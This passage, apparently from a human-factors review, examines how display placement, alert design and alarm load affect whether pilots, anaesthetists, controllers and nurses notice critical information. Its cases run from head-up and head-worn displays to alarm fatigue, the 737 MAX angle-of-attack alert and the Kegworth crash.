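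In the pooled simulator data, pilots using head-up displays missed 36% of events outside the window, compared with 27% for pilots without them, even though the displays are supposed to let pilots watch that area. For events in the cockpit, the miss rates were 46% with the display and 51% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. None of the events appeared on the head-up display itself, so the data don't measure how well pilots noticed changes on it.

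*Allocation of Attention With Head-Up Displays* (Wickens and Ververs, 1998) describes a trade-off between scanning and clutter. A head-up display saves the pilot from looking down, but it also puts lines and numbers over the view where she is looking for other aircraft. This clutter can hide an object or make it harder to pick out.

Another explanation is attentional tunnelling, also called cognitive capture, in which a person's attention stays fixed on one source of information and she misses important things elsewhere, even if nothing hides them. For example, a pilot on final approach who is concentrating on speed figures superimposed on her view of the runway may not notice a jet taxiing onto it, even though she is looking straight at the jet. This is a form of inattentional blindness. Moving the display closer to the runway can't cure it, because the figures already overlap the runway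 in her view.

Wickens and Ververs tested the trade-off in two experiments in which pilots flew a simulated light aircraft in cruise. The pilots had to notice new instructions for heading, speed or altitude on the display and spot other aircraft outside. In the first experiment, 20 pilots spotted aircraft better with the head-up display but noticed new instructions better with the head-down one. The researchers attributed the head-down advantage to legibility. In clear weather, even the brightest head-up symbols had a contrast ratio of only 1.35 to 1 against the scene, compared with 103 to 1 for the brightest symbols on the black head-down display.

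The second experiment used equal contrast and a more realistic simulator. Pilots then noticed both kinds of event better with the head-up display. Extra information on the screen made them worse at noticing both, whether the screen was up or down, but dimming the extra items reduced the harm to spotting aircraft. Leaving items off a head-up display, or dimming them, can therefore matter as well as the display's position.

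The pilots in these experiments knew what to look for. In the first experiment, something happened every 5 to 30 seconds, so they had good reason to keep searching the sky. Results for rare events are less favourable. In 1980, Edith Fischer and her co-workers found that pilots were more likely to miss an unexpected aircraft on the runway with a head-up display, but the researchers did not test whether the difference was statistically reliable. According to Wickens and colleagues, a later meta-analysis confirmed this disadvantage for very rare events and found that the display helped with most other tasks.

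The 2009 data don't fit this pattern neatly. Pilots with head-up displays missed more of the events that followed an earlier failure than pilots without them (40% against 28%). They missed fewer of the first surprises (37% against 48%), though this difference was not statistically reliable. The group without head-up displays included pilots with highway-in-the-sky displays, whose high miss rates may have hidden a disadvantage of head-up displays. The pooled data support the claim that head-up displays make some outside events easier to miss, but they can't show that this effect is greatest when the event is a complete surprise.

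The highway displays drew pilots' attention down into the cockpit and away from the window, so they also show that tunnelling doesn't require one image on top of another. Mumaw describes how pilots using ordinary instruments can similarly focus too much on a few areas and miss a change elsewhere, and gives the crash of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 as an example. Even a display in the best position can be neglected in this way, and central placement has also not eliminated complacency about automation that usually works.

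### When the monitor is behind the anaesthetist

In an operating room, the patient monitor may be behind the anaesthetist, so she has to turn around to see it. Pfarr, Ganter and colleagues (2019), in *Avatar-Based Patient Monitoring With Peripheral Vision*, cite observations that anaesthesia staff look at the monitor for only about 5% of a procedure, and less often when they are busy. The anaesthetist may be unable to turn around when the patient is most likely to need close watching, such as while she is putting in a breathing tube.

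A head-worn display puts the patient's vital signs in front of one or both of the wearer's eyes and moves with her head. Liu, Jenkins and colleagues (2010), in *Monitoring with head-mounted displays in general anesthesia*, tested one during real operations. Six anaesthetists each treated six patients, alternating between the usual monitor alone and the usual monitor plus the head-worn display. With the head-worn display, they looked towards the anaesthesia workstation 21.0% of the time, compared with 25.3% without it, and towards the patient and the surgical field 55.9% of the time, compared with 51.5%. Each difference amounts to about 80 seconds in a case of median length (31 minutes).

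That is a modest change, and gaze alone doesn't show that the patient benefited. An anaesthetist facing the patient may be reading the numbers in front of her eye, just as a pilot with a head-up display can face the runway without attending to it. Liu and his co-workers raised this point about their own earlier experiments.

Elrose, Hill and colleagues (2021), in *The Use of Head-Worn Displays for Vital Sign Monitoring*, reviewed 15 studies of head-worn displays, with a median of 11 participants. All seven studies that measured gaze found some change in where clinicians looked, usually more time on the patient or the procedure and less on the monitor. Two of the three studies on detecting changes in vital signs found an improvement. Seven of the 15 studies involved real patients, but none reported deaths, injuries or complications, so the review provides no evidence on whether the displays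 make patients safer.

The two positive results on vital signs are weaker than the count suggests. In one study, surgeons using the head-worn display noticed every abnormal reading and responded almost twice as fast as with the normal monitor, but only four surgeons took part. In the other, 84% of the 37 urologists responded faster with the display, but they all used the two set-ups in the same order, so practice may have affected the result. Simulated blood loss was about the same with both set-ups. The third study randomised its 14 surgical residents and found only a trend towards faster detection, which could be due to chance. It had the highest quality score, 92%, compared with 58% and 63% for the others.

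Two simulator experiments that Liu's team published in 2009, each with 12 anaesthetists, help explain when a head-worn display is useful. In the first, the anaesthetists did not notice unexpected events any more often or any faster with the display. In the second, they had to put in a breathing tube or hold a surgical tool with both hands, which made it hard to attend to the normal monitor. The head-worn display then helped them detect fast breathing and abnormal blood pressure more often and sooner, but it didn't help them detect breathing that was too weak.

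This makes sense if the head-worn display helps mainly by removing an obstacle. An anaesthetist with free hands and a moment to spare can turn to look at the normal monitor, so the display helps her very little. When she can't turn, she may see the information only if it is in front of her eye. A hospital that tested the display only on staff who were free to look around might wrongly conclude that it was useless.

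The format also mattered. The anaesthetists detected more events with the head-worn display than with the normal monitor when the relevant vital sign appeared as a number, but fewer when it appeared as a waveform. This may be because a clinician can read a number at a glance but may have to watch a waveform for several seconds to see that its shape or rhythm has changed. The study had so few participants that the waveform result needs repeating. Elrose and colleagues conclude that there is no strong evidence of harm on any outcome.

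Liu's team also staged events in the room, such as the patient opening their eyes under anaesthesia or a medical student fainting. The anaesthetists noticed these about as often with the head-worn display as without it. This result is mildly reassuring about attentional tunnelling, but a study of 12 people could easily miss a drop in detection as small as the nine percentage points found for pilots with head-up displays.

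### Making up for a poor position

Designers can't always put information close to where people are looking. An air traffic controller's radar screen is so large that many aircraft are far from the centre of her gaze, and any of them may need an alert. She can still notice the alert if its format suits peripheral vision.

In *Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications*, Imbert, Hodgetts and colleagues (2014) tested five alert designs on 30 air traffic specialists, five of whom were controllers. The participants guided an aircraft around a route on a 30-inch screen and clicked on any other aircraft that showed an alert. Every alert appeared more than 15 degrees from the aircraft they were guiding. Each participant saw 40 alerts, eight of each design, for a total of 240 per design.

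| Alert design | Missed, out of 240 | Effect on guiding the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Static orange-red text | 20 | Little disruption |
| Blinking coloured text | 21 | Little disruption |
| Yellow chevrons pulsing around the aircraft's label | 0 | Little disruption |
| Circles closing in on the aircraft | 0 | Less accurate |
| Rest of the screen darkens and the aircraft vibrates | 0 | Less accurate |

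Movement worked much better than colour. People also took about three seconds longer, on average, to respond to the two text designs. French controllers already used both at work, the static text for warnings and the blinking text for urgent alerts, such as two aircraft getting too close. In the experiment, the blinking text was no more noticeable than the static text. Distance had less effect than design. People were slower to respond to alerts more than 23 degrees away, but they missed slightly fewer of them (18, against 23 of the nearer ones).

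The closing circles and the darkened screen were the most noticeable designs, but participants made more mistakes guiding their own aircraft when these were used. Some also said the darkened screen forced them to interrupt work that could be more important than the alert. Imbert and colleagues preferred the pulsing chevrons because these drew attention without measurably harming the main task.

The chevrons' size and color may have helped people notice them, as well as their movement. They were larger than the blinking text, and they were yellow, which people see better than red at the edge of vision. The experimenters had also told participants to put alerts first, and an alert came about every 30 seconds. A design that nobody misses under those conditions could still go unnoticed if it appears twice a year. The comparison between designs is more likely to carry over to real control rooms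 than the zero miss rates are.

Pfarr and colleagues applied the same idea to vital signs, using an avatar they had developed, an animated figure of the patient whose body changes with the readings. Its lungs move at the patient's breathing rate, for example, and its skin turns purple when blood oxygen is too low. The avatar shows each reading only as too low, normal or too high. This loses detail, but a large coloured figure may still be recognisable when a row of digits is too blurred to read.

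A study at two Swiss hospitals compared an avatar-based patient display with a conventional monitor. Thirty-eight anaesthesia staff took part, and the results of 30, about half of them nurses, were analysed. Each participant watched a cartoon cat on a laptop while the patient display ran on a second screen, 45 degrees to the left. An eye tracker checked that they kept looking at the cat. The second screen showed 18 changes in the patient's condition with the avatar and the same 18 with the conventional monitor. After each change, participants said what they thought had changed.

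The researchers reversed the order of the changes for about half of the participants. The median number detected rose from 3 with the conventional monitor to 12 with the avatar in one version of the test, and from 3 to 8 in the other. No participant did worse with the avatar. The avatar clearly helped, but the gain differed by four changes between the two versions, which suggests that the size of the benefit is uncertain.

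Results for individual vital signs, which the study gives for 29 people, show a large gap in what the avatar conveyed.

| Change | Detected with conventional monitor | Detected with avatar |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure too high | 1 of 29 | 29 of 29 |
| Blood pressure too low | 4 of 29 | 10 of 29 |
| Breathing rate too high | 4 of 29 | 25 of 29 |
| Breathing rate too low | 4 of 29 | 4 of 29 |
| Pulse too high | 29 of 29 | 28 of 29 |
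| Pulse too low | 17 of 29 | 1 of 29 |

Seven of the vital signs could be too high or too low, and with the avatar, more people noticed the high reading than the low one for all seven. Still, 24 of the 29 people noticed low oxygen, which changes the colour of the figure's skin, and 16 noticed a low body temperature. The avatar did worst with slow breathing, shallow breathing and a slow pulse, probably because these reduce the figure's movement, and peripheral vision responds to movement. This is a serious weakness for an anaesthetist, because a patient who is breathing too slowly may need help at once.

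The test was also far easier than an operation. Participants only had to look at a cat, they knew a change would come every time, and the experimenter asked them about each one. An anaesthetist in theatre may go for an hour without a change, and nobody prompts her when it comes. Pfarr and colleagues accept that only a realistic simulator or a real operating room can show whether the benefit lasts.

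Most of what participants noticed with the conventional monitor came from its sound. It beeped with each heartbeat, so they could hear the pulse speed up or slow down, and the pitch of the beep fell when the patient's oxygen did. This is why 17 people noticed the slow pulse even though they couldn't read the screen, while only one noticed that the avatar had stopped pulsing normally. Pfarr and colleagues suggest combining the avatar with sound.

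## How do warnings reach a supervisor who is away from the display?

Supervisors often can't see the displays they are responsible for. In many hospitals, a senior anaesthetist oversees junior colleagues in several operating rooms at once. While she is helping in one room, she can't see the monitors in the others, so any warning from those rooms has to reach her where she is.

### Six operating rooms on one small screen

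In *An exploratory clinical evaluation of a head-worn display based multiple-patient monitoring application*, Schlosser, Grundgeiger and colleagues (2019) tested a head-worn display as a way to get warnings to a supervisor who is elsewhere. Eight supervising anaesthetists each watched over six operating rooms for three hours with the display and three hours without it. The display showed the vital signs and alarms of all six patients. The number of alarms was similar in both conditions (medians of 42.0 and 40.5), but the anaesthetists noticed 66.7% of them with the display and 7.1% without it, or roughly 28 alarms compared with three.

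Head-worn displays have made much less difference to anaesthetists caring for a single patient, who, unlike a supervisor in another room, can usually turn to look at the monitor.

The alarm figures come from only six of the eight anaesthetists, who pressed a button whenever they noticed an alarm. The difference was statistically significant (*P* = .028), which is about what the usual signed-rank test gives if all six did better with the display. Button presses are an imperfect measure because a supervisor who heard an alarm while talking to a surgeon might not have pressed the button, and wearing the device may have reminded people to press it. According to Elrose and colleagues, the display gave alarms as sounds as well as images, so part of the benefit may have come from the sound.

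The supervising anaesthetists did not notice alarms any faster with the display. This comparison is weak, because each of them noticed only about three alarms without it, and a monitor was probably nearby when those went off. Each room also had its own anaesthetist, who could attend to the patient even if the supervisor missed the alarm. The study therefore shows that the display kept supervisors better informed, but not that it made patients safer.

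The display tended to distract the anaesthetists during demanding procedures, and half of them found it too big or too heavy. Kuge, Grundgeiger and colleagues (2021), in *Design and Evaluation of a Head-Worn Display Application for Multi-Patient Monitoring*, tested a newer design with six supervisors in a simulator. The supervisors noticed and responded to events in several rooms, but said that having the patients' data constantly in view increased their mental workload.

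A three-hour session can't show what happens once the novelty wears off. In *Supervising Multiple Operating Rooms Using a Head-Worn display*, Grundgeiger, Münz and colleagues (2023) studied how supervisors and their co-workers experienced a head-worn display over time. Co-workers' experience matters because the display could change how a team communicates. A junior anaesthetist who knows that her supervisor can see the patient's blood pressure may not call about it, even though the supervisor may be too busy to look.

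### A watcher at a central station

Many hospitals monitor heart patients by telemetry, which sends each patient's heart signal to a screen elsewhere. They often employ a monitor watcher, a nurse or technician who sits at a bank of these screens and contacts the patient's nurse when something looks wrong. The patient's nurse no longer has to be near a display, but the watcher now has to notice the warning and reach the nurse, who then has to respond.

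One watcher may have between 16 and 72 patients, according to Veeva's trial record for *Effect of Monitoring System Design on Response Time to Cardiac Arrhythmias*. *Patient Load Effects on Response Time to Critical Arrhythmias in Cardiac Telemetry* (Segall, Hobbs and colleagues, 2015) describes a randomised trial in which 42 watchers had to respond to a simulated cardiac arrest. At the time, hospitals had no guidelines on how many patients a watcher should have. AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety website run by a US government agency, cites research showing that watchers responsible for more than 40 patients recognise serious heart rhythms significantly later. Some hospitals therefore give watchers far more patients than the number at which delays appear.

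In simulated cardiac events on real wards, staff responded faster when the unit's own nurses watched the monitors than when remote watchers did. Staff often have to see the patient to tell whether an alarm is real. Someone on the ward can walk over and check, but a remote watcher has to persuade a busy nurse to go.

Watchers can also spare nurses many alarms. NEJM Journal Watch, which summarises medical research for clinicians, describes a two-month study of about 1,200 telemetry patients at an urban teaching hospital. On an average day, 66 patients generated five alerts each, for a total of 330, or about one every four minutes. The watchers stopped 87% of all alerts before they reached a nurse or doctor. At that rate, about 43 alerts a day would get through, or roughly one every half hour.

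None of the alerts for the most dangerous rhythms led anyone to call the resuscitation team, so even these were probably mostly false. But the 87% figure doesn't show how often a watcher wrongly dismissed a genuine alert. Finding that out would require an independent review of the heart traces.

There is little evidence that watchers improve patients' outcomes. Relias Media's *Are Dedicated Monitor Watchers Necessary?* describes a comparison on a 26-bed cardiac unit, which had a watcher for nine months and none for another nine. Deaths and transfers to critical care did not differ significantly between the 1,185 patients with a watcher and the 1,198 without. Deaths are rare enough on such a unit that a study of this size could easily miss a modest benefit. The watchers were nurses with only 26 patients to follow, so a technician with 60 might do worse.

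When central monitoring fails, the equipment is rarely the only cause. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* cites Kukielka and co-workers' analysis of incident reports, in which nearly all the incidents that led to death or severe temporary harm involved a failure by people or in procedures. This fits a system in which the monitor detects the problem but the warning still has to pass through several people.

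### Alarms sent to a phone or a wrist

A hospital can also send alarms straight to the pager, phone or badge of the person responsible. Nobody watching a display then has to relay the alarm, but that watcher might have recognised it as false. How well this works depends heavily on which alarms the hospital forwards.

*Impact of Emergent Physician Notifications from Mobile Cardiac Outpatient Telemetry*, a trial of heart monitors that patients wear at home, reports that 85% of urgent notifications led to unscheduled contact between the patient and a healthcare provider. The researchers set strict criteria to pick out events likely to need action. For instance, a pause in the heartbeat had to last 10 seconds, which they admit is longer than most doctors would be comfortable with. They looked only at each patient's first urgent event, so the figure doesn't show whether doctors would respond as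 readily to a fifth or a tenth.

A supervisor can feel a warning even when her eyes and ears are busy. *Augmenting Critical Care Patient Monitoring Using Wearable Technology* (Andrade, Quinlan and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with a device that vibrates against the forearm, using different patterns to show how much a vital sign has risen or fallen. Ten engineering students detected these signals better than equivalent sounds. Six said the sounds were poor at attracting attention, but nine found the device uncomfortable. A vibrating alarm also alerts only the nurse responsible for the patient, whereas an audible one disturbs everyone in the room.

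### A colleague who calls

A person can add judgment that an automatic message lacks. In the largest test of this idea, clinicians in a remote "control tower" at a hospital in St Louis monitored operations in dozens of operating rooms. A dashboard listed current alerts and each patient's risks. The clinicians decided which alerts were important enough to pass on, then contacted the anaesthesia staff in the room by phone or secure message. They also reviewed some anaesthetic plans and sent recommendations. *An Intraoperative Telemedicine Program to Improve Perioperative Quality Measures*, which covers an earlier pilot trial, says that filtering alerts this way might reduce fatigue among the staff who receive them.

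The main trial, *Effect of telemedicine support for intraoperative anaesthesia care on postoperative outcomes* (King, Fritz and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned operating rooms to telemedicine support or usual care. Within 30 days, 630 of 35,302 patients (1.8%) in the telemedicine group had died, compared with 649 of 36,625 (1.8%) in the usual-care group. Rates of respiratory failure, kidney injury and delirium also did not differ significantly.

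The small number of calls helps explain this. The control tower contacted staff about alerts for about 6% of the patients assigned to it. In a sample of its contacts with the operating room, staff followed the advice about half the time. Based on these figures, alerts led to action for about 3% of patients. Even if acting on an alert halved a patient's risk of death, and those patients started with an average risk, the overall death rate would fall only from 1.80% to about 1.77%, a relative reduction of 1.5%. Despite its size, the trial could not have detected a change this small, because its results were compatible with anything from a 13% reduction in deaths to a 16% increase.

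Staff in the usual-care group may also have benefited from the control tower. Many anaesthesia staff took turns working there, and those who had received its messages during one operation could apply what they learned in the next. Every operating room also already had someone beside the patient with a monitor. The result is evidence against adding remote monitoring to ordinary surgery, but it is weaker evidence about a supervisor who would otherwise have no information.

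### Why sending more alarms can reduce what gets through

When an event is rare, nearly all the alarms for it can be false even if the detector is good, so a supervisor who is sent every alarm may have to ignore most of them.

Suppose a monitor checks patients 1,000 times, and a dangerous event is present in one check. The monitor's sensitivity, the share of true events that set it off, is 90%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of normal checks that set it off, is 5%. On average, it produces 0.9 true alarms and 999 × 0.05 = 49.95 false ones, so about one in 57 alarms is true.

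The share of alarms that are true is called the positive predictive value. In general,

positive predictive value = *s* × *p* / (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)),

where *s* is the sensitivity, *f* is the false-alarm rate and *p* is the probability that an event is present. In this example it is 0.9 / 50.85, or just under 2%.

The next table shows what happens if a designer changes one number and leaves the others alone.

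| Version of the monitor | Alarms for each true one | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57 | 1.8% |
| Sensitivity of 100% | 51 | 2.0% |
| False-alarm rate of 1% | 12 | 8.3% |
| Used on patients with ten times the risk | 6.5 | 15.4% |

Perfect sensitivity barely helps, because nearly all the alarms come from checks where nothing is wrong. Monitoring only high-risk patients helps much more, even with the same equipment. Making a monitor more sensitive often means lowering its threshold, which also raises the false-alarm rate.

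A person who ignores such alarms isn't necessarily being careless. If each check takes a minute, staff spend almost an hour checking alarms for every true one they find. That may be worthwhile if it saves a life, but a nurse with other patients may not have the time.

The share of real events that get a response depends on how many the monitor detects and how often staff respond to its alarms. In a hypothetical example, one system detects 90% of events but produces so many false alarms that staff respond to only 40% of its alarms. If staff can't tell true alarms from false ones, they respond to 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of events. Another system detects only 70% of events, but staff trust it and respond to 80% of its alarms, so they respond to 56% of events. The second system would lose its advantage if staff responded to both equally often, so the argument for sending fewer alarms depends on how much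 more often staff respond as a result.

### The cry-wolf effect

People who receive many false alarms tend to respond less often, or more slowly, to later alarms. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. In hospitals, the term "alarm fatigue" covers both this effect and the general strain of constant alarms.

In 1995, James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton tested how closely people's response rates to alarms follow the alarms' reliability. Participants had to respond to alarms while busy with another task. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. For about 90% of participants, the share of alarms they responded to roughly matched the share that were true. Most of the rest responded to nearly all or nearly none.

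This pattern, known as probability matching, leads people to miss real events if they can't tell which alarms are true. Someone who responds to a quarter of the alarms at random, for example, will miss three-quarters of the real events. At a reliability of 2%, strict matching would mean ignoring 98% of alarms, although the experiment didn't test reliability that low and its participants weren't responsible for patients.

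Christopher Bonafide and colleagues found a similar pattern in real nurses in 2015, using video recordings from a children's hospital. About 87% of the clinical alarms in intensive care and 99% of those on the ward needed no action. Nurses took longer to respond if they had been exposed to more of these unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours. They may also have been slower because they were busier, since sicker children set off more alarms and need more care.

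*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* reports more recent data from three Swedish emergency departments and divides clinical alarms into two levels. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm level 1 alarms and 132 seconds to confirm level 2 alarms. An extra 250 alarms an hour, roughly the difference between early morning and the afternoon peak, was associated with an added delay of about 2 seconds for level 1 and 52 seconds for level 2. Staff seem to have kept up their response to level 1 alarms at the expense of level 2. This study has the same problem as the children's hospital study, because the hours with the most alarms are also likely to be the busiest.

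False alarms don't always cause a cry-wolf effect. In 2009, Christopher Wickens, Stephen Rice and co-workers analysed 495 alerts that warned US air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft. About 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored more alerts overall, but there was no evidence that they ignored more true ones or responded more slowly. Often they had changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared.

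The controllers had a radar picture that let them judge each alert. An anaesthetist in another room who gets only a beep has nothing to judge it by, so she can only respond to every beep or guess which ones matter. This is one good reason to send vital signs along with an alarm. The head-worn display did this, but it also gave the wearer more information to take in.

### How many alarms people receive

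Andrade and colleagues cite figures of up to 700 alarms per patient per day in intensive care, or about one every two minutes. *Anesthesiology Control Tower*, an early study of the St Louis system, reports that anaesthesia staff may see one every three minutes, and more often as patients lose or regain consciousness.

The three Swedish departments recorded 396,011 alarms in October and November 2023. More than 85% were technical alarms, which signal an equipment problem such as a detached electrode. Alarms averaged 18 per nurse per hour in the urban hospital, 17 in the university hospital and 10 in the rural one.

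The process industries, such as oil refining and chemicals, have set numerical limits for this kind of load. The best-known guidance is EEMUA 191, published by a British-based association of companies that operate industrial plants. Its ratings for the average alarm rate in normal operation are as follows.

| Average rate for one operator | Alarms per hour | Judgment in EEMUA 191 |
|---|---|---|
| More than one a minute | More than 60 | Very likely to be unacceptable |
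| One every 2 minutes | 30 | Likely to be over-demanding |
| One every 5 minutes | 12 | Manageable |
| Less than one every 10 minutes | Fewer than 6 | Very likely to be acceptable |

ISA-18.2, an American standard from the International Society of Automation, treats about 6 alarms an hour as acceptable and about 12 as the most an operator can manage. More than 10 alarms in 10 minutes count as an alarm flood, and a plant should spend less than about 1% of its time in one. The standard also recommends giving about 5% of alarms the highest priority and 80% the lowest, so that an urgent alarm stands out.

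By these limits, nurses in the two larger Swedish hospitals had too many alarms, and so did the anaesthetists in the head-worn display study, whose six patients set off about 14 alarms an hour. The comparison is rough because a control-room operator is expected to diagnose a fault and adjust the plant, whereas a nurse may only have to reattach a sensor. But the nurse has to walk to the bed, while the operator is usually already sitting in front of the alarm panel.

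Many industrial plants have not met the limits either. Matrikon, which sold alarm-management software, reported averages of about 1,200 alarms a day in oil and gas plants and 2,000 in power plants. One alarm every 10 minutes would be 144 a day. Matrikon had a commercial interest in the problem, and its customers may have had worse alarm problems than most plants.

A plant can also meet the limit on average alarm rate all year and still overwhelm its operators in the few minutes when they most need the alarms. Before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms in about 11 minutes, or one every two and a half seconds, which was too fast for anyone to read and assess each one.

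### Cutting the number of alarms

Many alarms stop on their own. In *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, monitors produced 6,571 alarms, of which staff acknowledged or silenced only 18.8%. The rest included 871 very brief alarms about patients' conditions, nearly half of all alarms of that type, which probably stopped without anyone touching the monitor. The unit's low-oxygen alarms lasted 27 seconds on average. A short delay before sounding would eliminate many of these alarms, but staff would also hear about real emergencies slightly later.

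Staff on a heart unit at Boston Medical Center changed the default heart-rate limits and stopped monitors from sounding alarms that would reset themselves. Deborah Whalen and colleagues reported in 2014 that audible alarms fell by 89% after these changes, from about 88,000 a week to 10,000. The study compared a single unit before and after, so other factors could have contributed. Fewer alarms also doesn't prove that nurses responded faster or more often to the remaining ones.

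There is much less evidence on that second step. The Swedish figures suggest that fewer alarms would speed up responses to level 2 alarms but hardly affect responses to level 1 alarms. The strict human filter tested in the St Louis trial did not improve patients' outcomes. Hospitals can be fairly confident that they can make wards quieter, but less confident that this will save lives.

A supervisor doesn't need to receive every alarm that her staff receive. The system could sound each alarm in the room first and forward it only if nobody confirms it within a set time. In the Swedish departments, staff confirmed three-quarters of level 1 alarms within 33 seconds. If the anaesthetists' operating rooms had followed the same pattern, waiting 33 seconds would have cut their alarms from 42 in three hours to about 10, or one every 17 minutes, which is well within the industrial limit. The same delay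 would have worked badly for level 2 alarms, a quarter of which were still unconfirmed after almost 15 minutes.

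## Does adding an instrument mean that people use it?

Installing an instrument doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on what it measures. The instrument may not work, as happened with an alert on the Boeing 737 MAX. The crew may overlook a working one, as in the Kegworth air crash of 1989. Or people may spend a lot of time looking at it and less time looking at something else, which is a concern with a breathing monitor for newborn babies.

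### The missing alert on the 737 MAX

An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle between its wings and the oncoming air. The 737 MAX measures it with a sensor on each side of the nose. If the two readings differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds, the words "AOA DISAGREE" should appear on the pilots' main displays. A disagreement mattered more on the MAX than on earlier 737s because the MAX had MCAS, an automatic system that pushed the nose down when the angle seemed too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty reading could set it off.

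Boeing intended every MAX to have the alert, but a mistake in the display software made it work only on aircraft with an optional gauge that showed the angle itself. Boeing said in May 2019 that its engineers had found the mistake in 2017, within months of the first deliveries. An internal review had concluded that the missing alert did not affect safety, so Boeing left the correction for a later software update. In its final report, from September 2020, the US House transportation committee said the alert did not work on about 80% of the fleet and criticised Boeing for not telling the Federal Aviation Administration or the airlines until after the first crash.

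That crash, of Lion Air Flight 610, killed 189 people in October 2018. Indonesia's accident investigators list the missing alert among nine contributing factors, mainly because it affected maintenance. Before the aircraft's second-to-last flight, mechanics had fitted a replacement angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The crew on that flight had serious trouble but landed safely. They reported that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, but they didn't report the angle-of-attack disagreement because no alert had appeared for it. An engineer cleaned out the air-pressure lines and left the faulty sensor in place, and the aircraft crashed the next morning.

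The Indonesian report does not conclude that the alert would have saved Flight 610. The alert would only have shown the pilots that the sensors disagreed. It would not have pointed them to MCAS, which Boeing had left out of their manuals, and they already had several other warnings to deal with. The maintenance argument is also incomplete, because the engineer could have traced the problem to the sensor without the alert if the earlier crew had logged the stick shaker, a stall warning that vibrated the controls for most of their flight.

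It is harder to establish whether an alert would have made a difference in the second crash. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people. Ethiopia's final report gives the most probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS after a faulty angle-of-attack reading. The reading went wrong just after take-off, so an alert could not have prompted a repair before the flight. It might have helped the pilots recognise the fault, but they had only about six minutes before the crash.

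### Kegworth: the gauges worked

On 8 January 1989, a British Midland Boeing 737-400 was climbing out of London on its way to Belfast when a fan blade broke in the left engine. The aircraft shook and the pilots smelled smoke. They throttled back the right engine, which was working normally, and then shut it down. The left engine failed on the approach to East Midlands Airport, and the aircraft hit the embankment of the M1 motorway near Kegworth, killing 47 of the 126 people on board.

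The cockpit had a vibration gauge for each engine, and the flight recorder shows that the left engine's vibration rose to the top of the scale. But neither pilot remembered seeing a high reading, according to the 1990 report by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch. When the captain asked which engine was causing the trouble, the first officer said, "It's the le... it's the right one."

The report discusses several reasons why the gauges may have had no effect. They were small dials among the secondary engine instruments. Each dial had short illuminated markers around its edge, which stood out less than the needles on older displays. Nothing flashed or sounded when vibration reached its maximum. The investigators recommended adding a feature to draw attention to the gauge when this happened.

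The captain told investigators that he rarely included the vibration gauges in his scan because he had found them unreliable in other aircraft. The 737-400's vibration sensors were much better than the older ones, but he had little reason to know this. In the SEEV model's terms, he gave the gauges a low value and had no particular expectancy that their readings would change.

The pilots had moved to the 737-400 from an earlier version of the 737 after a one-day course on the differences. No simulator with the new engine display was available to them, so they were likely to see their first abnormal engine reading on it in a real emergency.

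A larger vibration gauge might not have been enough. The main engine instruments also showed abnormal fan speed, temperature and fuel flow in the left engine, and the pilots did not take in those readings either. According to the report's formal statement of causes, they reacted too soon and contrary to their training, before they had absorbed the instrument readings. The shaking then died down as they throttled back the right engine, which persuaded them that they had chosen correctly. This was a coincidence, because the captain had also disconnected the automatic throttle and the left engine had settled at a lower power.

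The captain later began to review what had happened, but a radio call interrupted him. Three cabin attendants and many passengers had seen flames from the left engine, but nobody told the pilots. A high-vibration alert could have helped in the first few seconds, when the pilots were deciding which engine was at fault. After that, they believed they had already fixed the problem, so an alert would have had to change their minds.

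### How much anaesthetists look at the monitor

People can spend little time looking at a display without neglecting it. Anaesthetists, for example, look at the patient monitor for about 5% of an operation, but they can still hear the patient's pulse and any alarms, and they may learn more from looking at the patient or the surgery.

*Anesthesia personnel’s visual attention regarding patient monitoring* (Roche, Maas and colleagues, 2022) tested whether anesthesia staff look at the patient monitor much more in an emergency, using simulations at a Zurich hospital. Pairs of one nurse and one doctor treated a lifelike mannequin for ten minutes at a time. In one scenario, the patient had mildly low blood pressure. The others were emergencies, such as a heart attack or a severe narrowing of the airways. The leader of each pair wore eye-tracking glasses.

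The leaders looked at the monitor 31% of the time across all scenarios. In emergencies, they made about 45% more fixations on its readings, but the total time they spent looking at them did not differ significantly. Roche and colleagues think people make more frequent but shorter checks when a patient's condition is changing quickly. Technical problems left only 23 usable sessions, and just four were not emergencies, so the study could easily have missed a difference in total time.

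The 5% comes from real operations and the 31% from simulations, including the mild cases, so these results don't show that emergencies account for the difference. Roche and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which anaesthetists looked at the monitor for 3–5% of the time while putting patients to sleep, whether the patient was real or simulated.

A second analysis of the Zurich simulations casts further doubt on the 31%. *Visual Attention of Anesthesia Providers in Simulated Anesthesia Emergencies* (Ljubenovic, Said and colleagues, 2022) used 99 of the emergency sessions and found that leaders looked at the monitor for a median of 30 seconds, or 5% of the ten minutes. Some of these sessions used a different type of display, but this made no significant difference. Dividing looking time by the number of fixations gives about 0.43 seconds per fixation in the first analysis and 0.15 in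 the second, which suggests that the two teams measured fixation length differently, but neither paper explains the gap. The finding that leaders check the monitor more often in emergencies is therefore more reliable than either percentage.

Ljubenovic and colleagues also tested adding a second display. In some sessions, the monitor showed the usual numbers on one half of the screen and an animated avatar of the patient on the other. Leaders looked at the numbers for a median of 24 seconds and at the avatar for seven. They spent about as long on the whole screen as leaders who had only the numbers, so looking at the avatar seems to have reduced the time they spent on the numbers. Leaders may have needed only a glance at the avatar to see which number to check. But they were all using it for the first time, so they may have preferred the familiar numbers.

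### A breathing monitor for newborn babies

About 5% of babies born at term need help to start breathing, and very premature babies need it much more often. A clinician holds a mask over the baby's face and pushes air into the lungs. If air leaks out around the mask, the lungs may not fill, but too much air can injure them. A common target is 4 to 8 millilitres per breath for each kilogram of body weight. For a baby weighing 800 grams, this is 3.2 to 6.4 millilitres, or roughly a teaspoon.

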